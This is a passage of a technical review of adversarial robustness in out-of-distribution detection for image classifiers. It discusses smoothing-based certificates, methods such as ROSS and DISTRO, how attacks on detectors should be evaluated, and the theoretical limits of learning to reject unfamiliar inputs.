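upper percentile = Φ(r/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If r is half of σ, these are the 30.9th and 69.1th percentiles. So if 69.1% of the noisy copies of a mailbox picture score below 0.6, no perturbation of that size can raise the median above 0.6.

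The bound depends on how far the attacker can shift the cloud of noisy copies. Suppose that 30.9% of the copies land in a high-scoring region. A given shift raises this share most when the region is everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Only the noise along that direction then matters, and shifting a normal distribution by half a standard deviation raises the share from 30.9% to 50%.

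The median also suits scores with no upper limit, such as the energy, because a few extreme scores barely affect it but can change an average by any amount. In an example from Chiang and colleagues where the noisy scores follow a standard normal distribution, the median can move by at most r/σ, while the average has no useful bound.

However, the bound is weak against an attacker who can change every pixel. A budget of 1/255 per pixel on a CIFAR image allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 0.22. With σ = 0.1 on the same pixel scale, the bounds are the 1.5th and 98.5th percentiles. At 8/255, the norm can reach 1.74, more than 17 standard deviations, and the guarantee allows almost any score.

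A detector also has to estimate the percentiles from a finite number of copies. With 25 copies, it must use the highest score to be 99.9% sure of exceeding the 69.1th percentile. Even the highest score would fall below the 98.5th percentile about 69% of the time. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that certificates usually use tens or hundreds of thousands of copies.

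### Certifying the smoothed confidence

In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues use randomised smoothing to bound the confidence of any classifier, whatever its architecture. They average the class probabilities over noisy copies. Because every probability lies between 0 and 1, the average can't change faster than √(2/π)/σ per unit of L2 distance. If the smoothed confidence p is above 50%, then for every perturbation shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), the confidence is at most

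p + √(2/π)·Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.12 and p = 60%, the confidence stays below about 80% within a radius of 0.03, which is too small to cover even a budget of 1/255. At p = 70% the formula gives 112%, which proves nothing. It gives a bound below 100% only when p is between 50% and about 66%.

However, the limit on the rate of change holds for every image, so a fixed radius is more useful for a detector. If an OOD image has a smoothed confidence of 20%, a perturbation of length 0.05 can add at most 33 percentage points, so the certified confidence is 53%. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and it is probabilistic because the average is estimated from noisy copies of the image. Franco and colleagues used 10,000 copies per image and allowed a failure probability of 0.1%.

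Their guaranteed AUROC is not comparable with GOOD's or ProoD's because they gave a score of zero to every image with p of 50% or less, even though an attacker may be able to raise the confidence on it. The radius also varies from image to image. ATOM had the highest guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-10 by this measure, 97.2%, but its certified classification accuracy was 0% because slight noise made it classify images as outliers.

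Ordinary classifiers also handle noise poorly. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes smoothed classifiers' poor performance to base networks that can't handle Gaussian noise. In Franco and colleagues' tests, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was 95.0% accurate on clean images, but its certified accuracy at σ = 0.12 was 28.1%.

Their method, DISTRO, puts a pretrained diffusion model in front of ProoD's classifier to remove the noise in a single step. Certified accuracy rose from 33.9% to 82.8%, with almost no change in accuracy on clean images. Under outlier attacks with a pixel budget of 0.01, the average AUROC rose from 64.2% to 83.2%. The gain was smaller, from 64.6% to 71.7%, when they retrained the methods with the same architecture and outliers. Some of the gain may also come from a weaker attack, since the denoiser's randomness makes gradients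 harder to estimate. DISTRO doesn't change the classifier, but it needs ProoD's discriminator, which is trained on outliers, so it isn't an option for someone without outlier data.

### Moving the input before scoring it

ODIN and PRO use gradients to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but they move the input in opposite directions. ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, takes one small step that raises the confidence:

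x̃ = x + η·sign(gradient of log S at x)

where S is the largest class probability after dividing the logits by a temperature, often 1,000, and η is the step size. The step separates the two kinds of image because, as Liang and colleagues found, the absolute gradients of log S tend to add up to more for in-distribution images than for OOD images with the same confidence.

ODIN cut the FPR from 34.7% to 4.3% on a CIFAR-10 classifier shown cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs. Liang and colleagues tuned the temperature and step size on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, an advantage a real detector wouldn't have. In the later paper *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) report an average FPR of 63.8% for ODIN on CIFAR-10, compared with 37.2% for maximum softmax. They argue that ODIN gives near-OOD images false confidence but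 adds little to in-distribution images, whose confidence is already high.

PRO, their own method, changes the image to lower its score instead. It takes a few signed steps and keeps the lowest score found, including that of the original image. On CIFAR-10, it takes three steps of 0.0003 when the score is maximum softmax. The idea is that OOD scores fall further than in-distribution scores. This does not contradict the finding behind ODIN, because that finding concerns images with equal confidence, whereas PRO relies on the average difference between the two groups.

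PRO lowered the average FPR on CIFAR-10 from 41.0% to 29.6% when applied to GEN, a score based on how evenly the class probabilities are spread. The benefit was smaller on ImageNet, where in-distribution scores also fell noticeably.

Stoica and colleagues attacked both methods. The table gives AUROCs at a budget of 4/255. The fDBD score estimates how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes.

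| Trained on | Detector | Under inlier attack | Under outlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | fDBD | 58.9% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | PRO with fDBD | 72.4% | 47.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum softmax | 48.7% | 25.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 50.4% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | fDBD | 32.9% | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | PRO with fDBD | 38.8% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum softmax | 32.4% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 27.8% | 31.4% |

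PRO helps much more against inlier attacks than against outlier attacks, probably because an inlier attack has already lowered the scores of in-distribution images. PRO's steps then lower those scores only slightly more, while still lowering the scores of OOD images. An outlier attack can leave an OOD image where the score is high and flat, so PRO's tiny steps have almost no effect.

The same reasoning in reverse suggests ODIN should resist outlier attacks better, and it does on CIFAR-100. The paper's text swaps these two ODIN figures. But on CIFAR-10, ODIN hardly differs from maximum softmax and does far worse under outlier attacks than under inlier attacks. So the evidence for a one-sided defence is good for PRO but weak for ODIN.

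### ROSS step by step

ROSS, the method that Stoica and colleagues propose, uses random noise and so favours neither direction. It works with any existing detection score that is higher for familiar inputs:

1. Make 25 copies of the input and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each.
2. Score every copy and take the median, M.
3. Find how far each score lies from M, and take the median of these distances. This is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is small when the scores agree.
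4. Compare M with a threshold S₉₅, set so that 95% of held-out in-distribution images have a higher median.
5. If M is at or below S₉₅, return M. If it is above, return M + (M − S₉₅)·λ/MAD, with λ = 0.05.

The last term is a bonus for stable scores. Stoica and colleagues expect in-distribution images to receive a larger bonus because noise should change their scores less. The threshold prevents images with consistently low scores from receiving the bonus.

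The following example uses invented scores, five copies instead of 25, and S₉₅ = 0.70:

| Image | Noisy scores | Median | MAD | ROSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (in-distribution) | 0.86, 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 1.84 |
| Fox (near-OOD) | 0.55, 0.79, 0.89, 0.94, 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.985 |
| Brick wall (far-OOD) | 0.20, 0.21, 0.21, 0.22, 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The cat and the fox have the same median, but the cat's bonus is 0.19 × 0.05/0.01 = 0.95, and the fox's is only 0.095. The brick wall's scores are as stable as the cat's, but its median is too low for a bonus. Dividing the median by the MAD would give 89 for the cat, 21 for the wall and 8.9 for the fox, so the wall would look more familiar than the fox.

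The bonus only raises scores that are already above S₉₅, so a detector that uses S₉₅ as its final threshold accepts the same images as one that uses the median alone. The bonus affects the decision only at a higher threshold.

In tests on unperturbed inputs, the bonus made little difference to the AUROC. With GEN as the base score, adding the bonus to the median raised the average AUROC from 83.7% to 84.7% on CIFAR-10 and changed it by no more than 0.03 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Stoica and colleagues don't report results under attack for the median alone, so the bonus's contribution to robustness is unknown.

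ROSS is cheap to run because a graphics card can process all the copies together. Scoring an image took 11.4 milliseconds instead of 9.6.

### Robustness at the price of ordinary detection

Stoica and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 detectors for 40 PGD steps with a budget of 8/255. These are the AUROCs, averaged over six OOD test sets:

| Base score | Outlier attack, base | Outlier attack, ROSS | Inlier attack, base | Inlier attack, ROSS |
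|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 3.8% | 52.7% | 27.9% | 52.3% |
| Energy | 3.2% | 51.2% | 20.8% | 57.0% |
| GEN | 3.5% | 54.3% | 26.0% | 56.9% |
| fDBD | 17.9% | 58.8% | 35.5% | 59.1% |

The improvements are large, but the results are still close to chance. Even with fDBD, the best base score, ROSS accepted 82.0% of attacked OOD inputs at a 95% TPR, compared with 95% for random scoring. On CIFAR-100, every version of ROSS had an AUROC below 45% at this budget.

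An AUROC near 50% is also easy to reach by destroying information. If the noise hid the image completely, an attack would have no effect, but neither would the image. The results for different noise levels, with GEN as the base score, show how far this goes:

| Noise (standard deviation) | Unperturbed | Outlier attack, 2/255 | Outlier attack, 4/255 | Outlier attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 77.7% | 55.7% | 18.9% |
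| 0.05 | 89.6% | 79.3% | 66.7% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 78.8% | 71.6% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.7% | 57.2% | 50.5% |

At the highest noise level, the detector barely works even without an attack. The 71.6% at 4/255 is better evidence for ROSS than any result at 8/255, because a detector that ignored its input couldn't score that high. For a system expected to face only very small perturbations, a noise level of 0.05 seems better than 0.1 because it gives a higher AUROC both without an attack and at 2/255.

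Even at the default noise level, smoothing considerably lowers AUROC on small images. In tests by Chen, Yeh and colleagues, GEN had an average AUROC of 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and 80.2% on CIFAR-100 without smoothing, compared with 84.7% and 69.8% with ROSS.

### The attacks behind these results

The main attacks used the gradient of the base score, not of the ROSS score, to find a perturbation that raised or lowered the score of a single image without noise. ROSS then scored noisy copies of the perturbed image. An adaptive attack, designed against the defence itself, would perturb the image to raise the median of the noisy scores. It could also search for places where the score is high and flat, since these receive the bonus.

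Attackers usually use expectation over transformation against a randomised defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the method. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws at every step, so that the perturbation works for typical noise and not just one draw.

Stoica and colleagues tried this attack on CIFAR-10 with five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255. It was weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving the AUROC about 3 percentage points higher and the FPR about 7 points lower. They argue that averaging over noise makes the gradient unreliable and that the base score gives a more precise one. They also report that attacks without access to gradients couldn't reliably degrade ROSS at budgets up to 8/255.

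Five copies may be too few for a fair test. In *DRIFT* (2025), increasing the number of random draws per gradient step from 5 to 20 lowered the accuracy of a classifier with a different randomised defence by about 19 percentage points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255.

To support their choice of attack, Stoica and colleagues cite a finding by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022, *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*) that averaging over noise offers no advantage at noise levels below 0.5. Gao and colleagues also concluded that most stochastic pre-processing defences have too little randomness to withstand even standard PGD. Their results make ordinary PGD a reasonable first test of ROSS, but are hardly a reason to trust a defence built on random noise. Until someone runs a larger attack on the full score, the AUROC of 58.8% is best read as an upper limit on ROSS's performance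 at 8/255.

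## Testing whether a robustness claim holds

Even a crude attack proves that a detector is weak if it succeeds, but a good AUROC under attack can come from either a robust detector or a poor attack. Judging a robustness claim therefore mostly means judging the attack used to test it. Several published claims failed when other researchers attacked the same detectors, usually because the original tests had left out a step.

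### Attack the whole detector

To test a robustness claim, an attack has to target the score used to accept or reject inputs, and its gradient has to pass through every operation between the pixels and that score. Researchers call this an end-to-end attack. Many tests attack only the class label, which is easier because the code already exists.

OSAD, a defence from 2020, shows what this can miss. It trains without outliers, on attacked in-distribution images. Extra layers filter noise out of the network's internal features, and part of the network learns to reconstruct the clean image from the attacked one. The original tests attacked the classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran that attack and an end-to-end one on OSAD and on their own detector, ATD, both trained on CIFAR-10:

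| Detector | Target of the attack | Classification accuracy | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAD | Classifier | 41.9% | 81.3% |
| OSAD | Detector | 77.7% | 54.4% |
| ATD | Classifier | 62.2% | 91.8% |
| ATD | Detector | 84.7% | 83.7% |

OSAD's AUROC without any attack was 82.7%, so the attack on the classifier barely affected detection. A classifier can be as confident in a wrong label as in the right one. The 54.4% is also a mild result, because it matches the figure for an attack on in-distribution images alone. When OOD inputs were attacked too, OSAD's AUROC was 25.1%.

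The tests of SaGD also relied on label attacks. The much stronger AutoAttack did less damage than single-step FGSM, which is a sign that the attack was aimed at the wrong target.

An attack on the right detector can still use the wrong loss. To attack detectors based on confidence, Chen and colleagues raised H(U; p), the loss that OE minimises on outliers, but raising it doesn't always raise the confidence. The picture with a confidence of 40.8% has a loss of 2.60. If an attacker lowers one class's probability to e⁻²⁰ and makes the other nine equal, the loss rises to 3.98 while the confidence falls to 11.1%. This hardly matters when the attack succeeds anyway, as it did against OE, but when an attack fails, the reason may be the choice of loss and not the detector's robustness.

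Lorenz and colleagues instead propose first testing every new detector on a standard set of adversarial examples aimed at the classifier. Attacks adapted to the detector come last in their roadmap, and they don't regard withstanding those attacks as the ultimate goal of OOD detection. A standard set makes results from different papers comparable, but it can't support a claim of robustness to attacks on the detector, because OSAD would have passed such a test with almost no loss.

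The test should also score each image as the detector would in use. OpenGAN, another detector in the same comparison, runs its network in training mode even at test time. Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that information then leaks between the images in a batch. For example, if a whole batch comes from one OOD dataset, the batch's average features may reveal this, but a deployed detector that receives one image at a time would not have that information.

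### Attack both sides, and report each one

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested older defences and ATD at a budget of 8/255, which they justify by showing that the attacked images look unchanged to a person. The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10 detectors, averaged over eight OOD test sets. HAT, a robustly trained classifier that uses no outliers, also supplies ATD's features. The results for HAT and OSAD use the OpenMax score, which recalibrates the logits using a probability model for each class.

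| Detector | Unperturbed | In-distribution attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| OSAD | 82.7% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 25.1% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| HAT | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

ATOM scored highest of these detectors on unperturbed inputs but lowest, at 6.7%, when both in-distribution and OOD inputs were attacked. The 6.7% is an unfair basis for judging the method, because ATOM never trains on attacked in-distribution images and Chen and colleagues never claimed that it withstands attacks on them. It is fairer to judge ATOM with only OOD inputs attacked. Its score was then 44.7%, which is still below chance and about half of the 88.9% that Chen and colleagues reported at the same perturbation budget on other test sets.

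On CIFAR-100, ATD's lead over ATOM nearly disappears in the fairer comparison, which attacks only OOD inputs. ATD scored 55.3% and ATOM 8.5% when both in-distribution and OOD inputs were attacked, but 73.9% and 72.8% when only OOD inputs were attacked. ATOM also did better on unperturbed inputs (92.5% versus 87.7%). Based on these results, someone who needs protection only from outlier attacks would have little reason to choose ATD.

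The two-sided figures are low partly because the attacker can use the full perturbation budget on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. Azizmalayeri and colleagues themselves say that attacking one side at a time is more reasonable in practice. Reporting results for all three attacks (in-distribution only, out-of-distribution only, and both) lets readers use the one that matches their own system.

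The re-test of ALOE has a different weakness. The retrained detector had an AUROC of only 84.3% before any attack, compared with 98.3% in the original tests, which used other OOD datasets and mostly a budget of 1/255. Training at 8/255 may explain some of the difference. So the fall to 28.7% under attack is good evidence that ALOE's training does not scale easily to 8/255, but it doesn't contradict the original result at 1/255.

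Most of the rival detectors also faced shorter attacks, with 10 PGD steps compared with 100 for ATD and ATOM. This favours the rivals, so it can't explain ATD's lead. It probably made little difference, because Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that 10 steps were enough for HAT and OSAD, and that ATD's AUROC stopped falling after about 50.

### Vary the budget

Whether a detector performs better than chance can depend on the attack budget. When both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked at 4/255, OSAD had an AUROC of 53.5%, HAT 63.3% and ATD 88.3%. At 8/255, these fell to 25.1%, 41.5% and 69.3%. The ranking stayed the same, but only ATD remained above chance.

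Testing several budgets also checks whether the attack is strong enough. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so the AUROC under a competent attack can't rise as the budget grows. With no limit, it should fall almost to zero, because the attacker could substitute an in-distribution image. If the curve levels off well above zero, the attack is missing perturbations that would fool the detector.

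This check would have shown that the FGSM test of Adversarial Outlier Exposure was too weak. Even an ordinary OE detector stayed above chance in that test, at budgets large enough to turn a light grey pixel black.

### Find a starting point where the gradient works

PGD needs a gradient, but a detector trained on outliers often has none near an OOD image, because every unit in some layer can be switched off there. Bitterwolf and colleagues explain that such a layer is unlikely around an in-distribution image, where a good classifier has to tell the classes apart.

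Consider a digit classifier with one hidden unit:

h = ReLU(average pixel value − 0.6)

One logit is 50h, where h is the unit's output, and the other nine are zero. For a uniform grey image with pixel values of 0.4, the unit outputs zero, so the confidence is 10%. The gradient is also zero, so signed PGD leaves the image unchanged even after 1,000 steps. Yet an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise every pixel to 0.7. The unit then outputs 0.1, which raises the logit to 5 and the confidence to 94%.

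Random restarts don't help here. If the attack starts by changing each of the 784 pixels by a random amount between −0.3 and 0.3, the changes nearly cancel and the average pixel value moves by about 0.006. A successful attack must move it by more than 0.2. Brightening the whole image by 0.3 succeeds in one step, without a gradient. A tester who used PGD with any practical number of random restarts would call this detector robust.

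Bitterwolf and colleagues changed their MNIST attack in several ways to deal with flat regions:

- **Smaller random starts.** They cut the largest random starting change from 0.3 to 0.01 to avoid landing in a flat region.
- **High-contrast starts.** They set every pixel above 0.7 to 1 and lowered every other pixel by 0.3, stopping at zero. A pixel of 0.8 becomes 1, and one of 0.5 becomes 0.2. These images were more likely to have a usable gradient.
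- **Steps that can be undone.** The attack starts with a step size of 0.1. If a step fails to raise the confidence, the attack goes back and halves the step size. After a successful step, it multiplies the size by 1.1. Without this, one long step can end in a flat region with no way out.
- **Starts from other networks.** They took the best perturbed images found against all the other networks and continued the attack from there.

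The last change is a transfer attack, which uses starting points found by attacking another network. It works because two networks trained on similar data often share weaknesses, even if only one of them has gradients that lead an attack to them. The change mattered most for CEDA, a method almost identical to OE that lowers the logarithm of the confidence on outliers. CEDA seemed much more robust than it was until the attack included transferred starting points, which reduced its AUROC on handwritten letters to 52.8%, close to OE's 50.9%.

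Azizmalayeri and colleagues used transfer attacks to check ATD's gradients. They used FGSM to perturb images against seven other detectors, then tested ATD on those images. With both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images perturbed, ATD's AUROC was between 86.5% and 92.8%, compared with 69.3% under the direct attack. If the transferred images had lowered AUROC more than the direct attack did, ATD's gradients would have been misleading. But they didn't use the transferred images as starting points for a further search, which would have been a harder test.

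### Keep the worst result for each image

Different attacks succeed on different images, so evaluators have to combine the results image by image. Suppose that PGD gets the first two of four OOD images accepted, and an attack from high-contrast starts gets the other two. Each attack alone has an FPR of 50%, but an attacker who tries both gets all four images accepted. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore kept the highest confidence that any attack found for each image and computed the AUROC from those values.

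Tied scores can also make a broken detector look better than it is, because AUROC counts a tie between an in-distribution input and an OOD input as half a success. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a detector called ROWL gave every image a score of either 0 or 1. Under attack on CIFAR-10, ROWL accepted 99.98% of OOD inputs and OE accepted 99.94%, but their AUROCs were 49.5% and 0.3%. ROWL's AUROC was higher because nearly all of its pairs were tied.

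Ties can also come from rounding. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, if one logit exceeds the other nine by 20, the confidence rounds to exactly 100%. If an attack raises all the OOD images to that confidence and most in-distribution images already have it, the detector can't separate them, yet its AUROC is close to 50%. Bitterwolf and colleagues propose a conservative AUROC that counts ties as failures, under which ROWL would score at most 0.02%.

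### How better attacks broke ATOM and ACET

Meinke and colleagues tested their certified detector, ProoD, against two earlier defences, ATOM and ACET.

Chen and colleagues had already tried to strengthen their own attack. Going from 40 PGD steps with one start to 100 steps with five restarts lowered ATOM's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.9% to 83.8% and raised its FPR from 20.6% to 26.9%. Such a small change from so much more computation could suggest that the attack was close to its limit.

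Meinke and colleagues instead used several kinds of attack, all aimed directly at the final detection score:

- Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, with 500 steps and five random restarts.
- A 200-step PGD that undoes unsuccessful steps, as above. It started from a lower-contrast version of each image, three random points within the budget, and three copies with barely any noise.
- SquareAttack, which uses no gradients and needs only the detector's scores, with 5,000 queries per image.

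They attacked the original networks from Chen and colleagues and retrained both methods with the original code, using their own architecture, outliers and budget. The attack budget was 0.01, about a third of the 8/255 used to train the original networks. The AUROCs below are for attacks on OOD inputs only. "Other CIFAR" means CIFAR-100 photographs for the CIFAR-10 detectors, and vice versa.

| Network | Trained on | Other CIFAR | House numbers | Smooth noise |
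|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, original | CIFAR-10 | 14.4% | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| ATOM, retrained | CIFAR-10 | 21.7% | 24.1% | 73.2% |
| ACET, original | CIFAR-10 | 80.5% | 87.6% | 98.3% |
| ACET, retrained | CIFAR-10 | 4.0% | 4.6% | 40.2% |
| ATOM, original | CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 15.0% |
| ATOM, retrained | CIFAR-100 | 50.3% | 67.0% | 80.7% |
| ACET, original | CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ACET, retrained | CIFAR-100 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 12.8% |

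The case against ATOM's original networks is strong. House numbers were one of the six test sets behind the 88.9% average for CIFAR-10, so even if the other five all scored 100%, the AUROC on house numbers under the 40-step attack must have been at least 33.6%. The new attack lowered it to 8.6% with a much smaller budget. Yoon and colleagues had measured 99.2% for ATOM on house numbers under small pixel changes, possibly with a different network or budget. The results also cast doubt on the 72.8% that Azizmalayeri and colleagues found for ATOM on CIFAR-100, since the original CIFAR-100 network's AUROC fell almost to zero on both photographic datasets.

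The evidence against ACET is less complete. Its original CIFAR-10 network withstood every attack Meinke and colleagues tried, despite their remark that the original networks did even worse than the retrained ones. They also describe the originally claimed AUROCs as near-perfect, but these were 88.9% for ATOM and 78.1% for ACET on CIFAR-10.

The robustness of ACET and ATOM seems to depend on the training run. ACET on CIFAR-10 was robust in its original form and failed after retraining, while ATOM on CIFAR-100 did the opposite. Meinke and colleagues report that training with either method can give inconsistent results, sometimes with almost no robustness. Testing a robustness claim about a training method therefore requires several training runs. The retrained ATOM network for CIFAR-100 was robust but less accurate, with a classification accuracy of 68.3% compared with 77.3% for OE.

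The result also depends on the OOD dataset. Under attack, the retrained CIFAR-10 version of ATOM had an AUROC of 98.4% on scene photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and 12.1% on crops from the same collection. On held-out images from its own outlier collection, it scored 22.3%. Its AUROC on those images was 73.4% even without an attack, compared with 99.7% for OE, so the retraining may have gone badly.

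### Test the attack on a certified detector

A certified detector can be used to measure how good an attack is. On all four of ProoD's main OOD test sets for each task, the attack lowered the AUROC to within 1.4 percentage points of the guaranteed minimum, so a stronger attack could not have done much better.

This doesn't prove that the same attack is near its limit on other detectors. Meinke and colleagues suggest that GOOD is harder to attack because the attacker has to raise the confidence in an essentially random class. Even ProoD had one large gap, on uniform noise, where the CIFAR-10 detector had a guaranteed AUROC of 35.0% and an AUROC under attack of 94.7%. The detector may be that robust around noise, but Meinke and colleagues think a more powerful attack might lower the AUROC under attack.

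### ATD, RODEO and AROS

No independent study appears to have re-tested ATD, RODEO or AROS with attacks designed against them. The evidence on their robustness comes from their developers and from comparisons in papers that propose competing methods.

Their own tests cover several of the steps above. When both in-distribution and out-of-distribution CIFAR-10 test images were attacked, AutoAttack lowered ATD's AUROC only from 69.3% to 68.8%. For RODEO, Mirzaei and colleagues trained on one CIFAR-10 class at a time. They report an average AUROC of 87.4% without an attack, 85.6% under an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients, 70.2% under 1,000 PGD steps and 69.3% under AutoAttack. This is the order one would expect from a detector with useful gradients. Mirzaei and Mathis also tested AROS at a budget of 16/255, with perturbations limited by their L2 norm, and with their adaptive version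 of AutoAttack.

Comparisons between papers give some further support. Mirzaei and colleagues measured 69.1% for ATD on CIFAR-10, close to the original 69.3%, so the basic result is reproducible. But they used a similar attack, and a different one might still lower the number. The RODEO and AROS papers also share a lead author, so the AROS paper's tests of RODEO are not fully independent.

ATOM also seemed stable when its developers increased the number of attack steps and restarts, but it later failed against other starting points and a different mix of attacks. Until someone outside these groups attacks the newer detectors as thoroughly, their AUROCs under attack are best read as upper limits, like those of ROSS.

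### What a report should state

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Whether the attacker has the parameters, the scores or only the decisions |
| Inputs attacked | Separate results for in-distribution inputs, OOD inputs and both |
| Target | The exact score and loss, and any part of the detector the gradient skips |
| Budget | Several sizes, the image resolution, and one budget large enough to defeat the detector |
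| Search | Steps, step sizes, restarts and the kinds of starting point |
| Other attacks | Results with transferred starting points and with a method that uses no gradients |
| Combining attacks | The worst score for each image, and how the AUROC treats ties |
| Measures | AUROC and FPR at 95% TPR for each OOD dataset, with and without an attack |
| Training | The number of runs and the spread between them |
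| Independence | Who designed the attack, and whether the trained network is available to others |

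## What the failures show about learned rejection

Many of the failed detectors had fixable flaws, such as badly chosen outliers. According to some arguments, learning to reject inputs from examples also has limits that no choice of outliers can remove. These arguments differ widely in how much they prove about detectors trained on outliers.

### Outliers cover only part of what a detector may meet

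The simplest argument has three premises:

1. A detector may meet any kind of input outside the classifier's classes, and nobody can list these kinds in advance.
2. The training outliers come from only some of them.
3. Training directly controls the detector's score around the training examples, but not elsewhere.

If so, rejecting the outliers reliably guarantees nothing about other OOD inputs.

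Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), studied a stricter case, in which the learner sees no outliers. Each problem pairs an in-distribution with an OOD distribution. The learner trains on labelled in-distribution inputs, and must then classify new ones and reject OOD inputs. They call detection learnable for a collection of problems if a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error on all of them, at a common rate, as the training set grows.

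Let R_in(h) be the error of a decision rule h on in-distribution inputs, R_out(h) its error on OOD inputs, and α the share of test inputs that are OOD. Fang and colleagues prove that learnability requires, for every α,

lowest value of [(1 − α)·R_in(h) + α·R_out(h)] = (1 − α)·(lowest R_in) + α·(lowest R_out)

This means the two errors must be able to reach their lowest values together, which they can't if the distributions overlap. In the extreme case where every input, in-distribution or OOD, is the same handwritten stroke, accepting it gives R_in = 0 and R_out = 1, and rejecting it gives R_in = 1 and R_out = 0. Each error can be zero separately, so the right-hand side is zero. But if 20% of test inputs are OOD, the best rule accepts everything and has an error of 20%. If 80% are OOD, the best rule rejects everything, and a learner that always accepts has an error of 80%. The training data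 don't show which case applies.

Keeping the distributions apart does not guarantee that detection is learnable either. Detection over all separated pairs is unlearnable if the available rules have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings they can produce. The theorem also assumes that, for every input, at least one rule rejects it, and that there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. For fully connected networks, and for detectors that threshold their softmax or energy scores, Fang and colleagues show that some architecture can learn every separated problem if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

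Digital images meet that condition, but there are too many of them for this to help much. A CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which gives about 10^7,398 possible images. Without further assumptions, a learner can infer nothing from one picture of a cat about a slightly different one, so it would have to see nearly every in-distribution image.

The positive results need additional assumptions. A nearest-neighbour detector approaches the lowest achievable error if the inputs are bounded, the in-distribution classes are learnable, and the two distributions are always at least some fixed distance apart. A fixed dataset such as CIFAR-10 requires a different condition, called compatibility. For each possible in-distribution, one rule must be nearly optimal against every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues leave near-OOD detection open because the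 distributions may overlap in some near-OOD tasks.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC. It excludes outlier exposure (OE) because OOD data may not be available for training, so its theorems don't prove that detectors trained on outliers must fail. Still, a finite set of outliers provides little information about the regions it doesn't cover, so the same difficulty probably arises there. ATOM's theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that some outliers surround the data.

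A detector can be useful even if some pairs of distributions require more training inputs than others. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) lets the required number depend on the problem. If OOD inputs are always more than a known distance τ from in-distribution ones, the paper's learner accepts everything within τ of a training input and rejects the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer in-distribution inputs as the training set grows. If the in-distribution also has a known maximum width, a single limit on the number of training inputs needed applies to all such problems.

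The same rule can be adapted to withstand attacks. With τ = 0.1 and a perturbation budget of ε = 0.03, the detector should accept only inputs within 0.07 of a training input. An attacked OOD input is still more than 0.07 from every training input. An attacked in-distribution input stays within 0.07 of a training input if it started within 0.04 of one, which becomes more likely with more training data. This works whenever τ is greater than 2ε, which is also the gap any detector needs to withstand attacks on both kinds of input.

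Covering the space of possible images would take too much training data. Dividing the space of CIFAR-sized images into cubes with sides of 0.1 gives 10^3,072 cubes. Real photographs occupy only a tiny part of this space, but nobody knows how many training images would be enough to cover that part.

Garov and Chaudhuri also obtain positive results without a fixed gap, if there is a known limit on how abruptly the in-distribution's density can change. The density must then fall gradually to zero before the OOD region begins, so few in-distribution inputs lie close to that region. This makes some near-OOD detection possible in theory, but it doesn't protect against an attacker, who can start from the OOD inputs closest to the in-distribution.

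However, their paper also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a set of rules that ordinary supervised learning can handle includes a perfect one. The counterexample uses rules that accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. These rules are easy to learn from labelled examples of both kinds, but in-distribution samples alone never reveal which number to exclude.

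### Whether detecting an attack is easier than resisting it

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) argues that robust detection can't be much easier than robust classification, even though noticing that something is wrong with an image seems easier than saying what the image shows. The argument depends on two premises: that classifying perturbed images correctly has proved very hard, and that anyone with a system that reliably rejects them or labels them correctly could turn it into a robust classifier.

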